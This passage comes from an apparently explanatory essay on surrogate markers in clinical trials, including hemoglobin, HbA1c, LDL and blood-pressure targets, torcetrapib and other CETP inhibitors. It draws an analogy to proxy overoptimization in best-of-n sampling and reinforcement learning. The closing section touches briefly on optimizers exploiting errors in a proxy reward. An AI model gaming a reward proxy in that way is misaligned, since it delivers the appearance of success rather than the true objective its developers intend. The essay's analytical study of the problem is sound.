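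A third trial, CREATE, compared a hemoglobin target of 13 to 15 with one of 10.5 to 11.5. There were 58 cardiovascular events at the higher target and 47 at the lower. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* gives a hazard ratio of 0.78, which must therefore compare the lower target with the higher. The hazard ratio for the higher target compared with the lower is 1.28, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.89.

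A trial with two targets can't reveal a peak between them. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) compared three targets using the records of 8,628 British dialysis patients. Relative to a target of 9.5 to 11.5, the hazard ratio for death over eight months was 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) for a target of 10.5 to 12.5, and 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54) for 12.5 to 14.5. Both intervals include 1, so the apparent rise and fall in benefit may be due to chance. Only 8% of the patients were still following the highest target after eight months. The estimate for that target also fell from 1.20 to 1.03 when the researchers put tighter limits on how much any one patient could count.

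### LDL cholesterol and blood pressure

Pushing a marker further can also help patients. Lowering LDL cholesterol has continued to reduce cardiovascular events at levels far below doctors' earlier targets. The next table shows three large trials, with LDL in milligrams per deciliter.

| Trial | Comparison | LDL reached | Hazard ratio, cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT (2005) | High or low dose of atorvastatin | 77 vs 101 | 0.78 (0.69 to 0.89) |
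| IMPROVE-IT (2015) | Statin with or without ezetimibe | 54 vs 70 | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |
| FOURIER (2017) | Statin with or without evolocumab | 30 vs about 90 | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.92) |

The three drugs lower LDL in different ways, which makes it more likely that the benefit comes from lower LDL itself. But none of the trials found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes, so the evidence that lower is better applies to heart attacks and strokes. The evidence also doesn't apply to every drug that lowers LDL. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* points out that adding niacin, one such drug, to a statin did not reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths in two trials.

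Two blood pressure trials, ACCORD-BP and SPRINT, compared a systolic target below 120 with one below 140 and had different results. ACCORD-BP enrolled a subset of the ACCORD patients, all with diabetes, while SPRINT excluded people with diabetes.

| Trial | Patients | Systolic pressure after a year | Hazard ratio, cardiovascular events | Hazard ratio, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD-BP (2010) | 4,733 | 119 vs 134 | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.06) | 1.07 (0.85 to 1.35) |
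| SPRINT (2015) | 9,361 | 121 vs 136 | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.89) | 0.73 (0.60 to 0.90) |

The two trials' results for cardiovascular events are compatible, although many people summarize them as one success and one failure. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. SPRINT also had twice as many patients and counted heart failure as an event. The results for deaths are harder to reconcile, since chance would produce that gap less than one time in 50. Diabetes is probably not the whole explanation. In 2024, the BPROAD trial used the same two targets in 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes and found a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.69 to 0.90) for cardiovascular events.

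### The marker or the means of moving it

A more aggressive target changes both the level of the marker and the treatment that patients receive, and either could be harmful. The marker may have an optimum, so that hemoglobin above some level is dangerous however a patient gets there, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart. Or the treatment may have other effects that increase with the dose. If the marker has an optimum, no drug should push the marker past it, but if the treatment causes the harm, another drug might safely move it further.

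Gerstein and colleagues list possible causes of the deaths in ACCORD: the HbA1c level itself, the size or speed of its reduction, changes in patients' drugs, more frequent low blood sugar, and undetected interactions between drugs at high doses. They found no clear answer, and a single trial with two targets can't separate these explanations. Doctors changed drugs or doses 4.4 times a year in the intensive group and 2.0 times in the standard group.

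Comparing trials that reached the same level by different routes is more informative. ADVANCE and ACCORD reached almost the same HbA1c, 6.5% and 6.4%, but deaths fell slightly in ADVANCE and rose in ACCORD. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 60. The American College of Cardiology's *Action in Diabetes and Vascular Disease* (2014) suggests that the pace and method of treatment matter. This fits the results better than its other suggestion, that the best HbA1c may lie between 6.0% and 6.5%, because the ACCORD median was inside that range. HbA1c fell by about 0.7 points in ADVANCE, from a median of 7.2%. In ACCORD it fell by 1.7 points, 1.4 of them in the first four months.

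The excess deaths in ACCORD's intensive group occurred only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%, according to an analysis that NEJM Journal Watch summarizes. If a low HbA1c were dangerous, the patients who reached the lowest levels should have done worst. Similarly, in an analysis of CHOIR that Birnie and colleagues cite, patients who missed their hemoglobin target, and those on high doses, had worse outcomes. Both findings count against the idea that pushing the marker past an optimal level caused the harm, but they don't prove that the drugs did. Patients who respond poorly to treatment may be sicker, and doctors tend to give them more of the drug.

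Low blood sugar could support either explanation, because it is both an extreme value of what the marker measures and a side effect of the drugs. Episodes that needed medical help were three times as common in ACCORD's intensive group, but the investigators judged only one death in each group to be probably related to low blood sugar.

### Torcetrapib

The clearest case of harm from the treatment itself is torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raises HDL cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raises it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 high-risk patients a statin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had improved both cholesterol markers, raising HDL by 72% and lowering LDL by 25%.

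On December 1, 2006, the trial's safety board counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it, and Pfizer ended the drug's development the next day, according to Pink Sheet (2006). In the final analysis, the hazard ratio was 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) for major cardiovascular events and 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) for death. Like the arrhythmia trial, this trial showed a surrogate paradox.

Torcetrapib probably didn't cause harm by raising HDL past an optimal level, because later CETP inhibitors raised HDL even more without increasing cardiovascular events. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that the drug raises blood pressure even in rats, which do not have CETP. The rise in blood pressure therefore can't come from CETP inhibition, the mechanism that improves HDL.

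*High-Density Lipoprotein* nevertheless argues that side effects cannot explain the whole failure. It calculates that the improvements in LDL and HDL should have cut mortality by 25% and 75%, and says that mortality instead rose by 25%, so side effects would have to account for an implausible 125% increase. (The 25% rise was in cardiovascular events; deaths rose by 58%.) Most of the 125% comes from assuming that raising HDL prevents deaths, so the calculation is better evidence against that assumption than against side effects. Another CETP inhibitor, dalcetrapib, supports this reading because it raised HDL without raising blood pressure and still produced no benefit.

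### Ranking treatments by the marker

Large outcome trials have tested four CETP inhibitors, so we can check whether the drugs rank in the same order by their effect on HDL as by their effect on cardiovascular events. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* gives the HDL figures for anacetrapib and dalcetrapib, and *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes* gives the hazard ratio for evacetrapib.

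| Drug | Rise in HDL | Hazard ratio, cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|
| Anacetrapib | 138% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |
| Evacetrapib | about 130% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Torcetrapib | 72% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 31% to 40% | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |

Someone choosing between torcetrapib and dalcetrapib by how much each raised HDL would have picked torcetrapib, which harmed patients, over dalcetrapib, which had no clinical effect. The trials enrolled different patients, but chance alone would produce a difference in outcomes this large only about one time in 24.

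Anacetrapib raised HDL the most of the four drugs and also had the best outcome, so choosing among them by HDL would have identified the best one. Its outcome was probably better because it also lowers LDL. Choosing by a marker can therefore lead to the right treatment even when the marker doesn't cause the benefit, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

UKPDS offers a less certain reversal. Insulin and sulfonylureas lowered HbA1c by 0.9 points relative to conventional treatment. Metformin, which the investigators gave to 342 overweight patients, lowered it by 0.6 points, from 8.0% to 7.4%, according to *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications*. Yet by the end of the long follow-up, metformin had reduced deaths by 20% (interval 5% to 32%) and the other drugs by 10% (2% to 17%). If these figures are taken at face value, choosing by HbA1c would have achieved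 half of the available reduction in deaths. But the two comparisons involved different patients, and the intervals overlap widely. The order also did not reverse for damage to small blood vessels, which insulin and sulfonylureas reduced by 26%, while metformin had no significant effect.

### Differences from best-of-n and reinforcement learning

These trials reveal little about the shape of a recovery curve. Most compare only two levels of intensity, so they can show that the higher level is worse but not where the outcome peaked. By contrast, researchers fitted the curves for reward models to many points from the same starting policy. Combining several medical trials adds points, but it also mixes different patients, drugs and lengths of follow-up.

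The trials also lack a denominator for the recovered fraction. Measuring it would require a group whose doctors adjusted treatment according to its effect on survival, but doctors can't observe that effect in time to act on it. A target trial can show whether pushing the surrogate harder helped or harmed patients, but not what share of the possible improvement it delivered.

Doctors also hold back in ways an optimizer does not. In ACCORD they reduced treatment when patients had low blood sugar, and the typical patient never reached the target of 6.0%. A safety committee reviewed the results about every six months and ended the intensive treatment when deaths rose. A reinforcement learning run has no such check unless a developer measures the true objective during training.

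Finally, these trials involved much less search than best-of-n. Doctors raised doses or chose from a short list of drugs that had already passed safety tests, while best-of-n can search thousands of answers and pick one that scores well only because of an error in the proxy. Drug discovery is a closer parallel because companies screen large numbers of molecules for their effect on a marker, as in Scannell and Bosley's model. A molecule that improves the marker but does damage elsewhere can pass such a screen, and the harm may only become visible in a trial large enough to measure the drug's effect on deaths.
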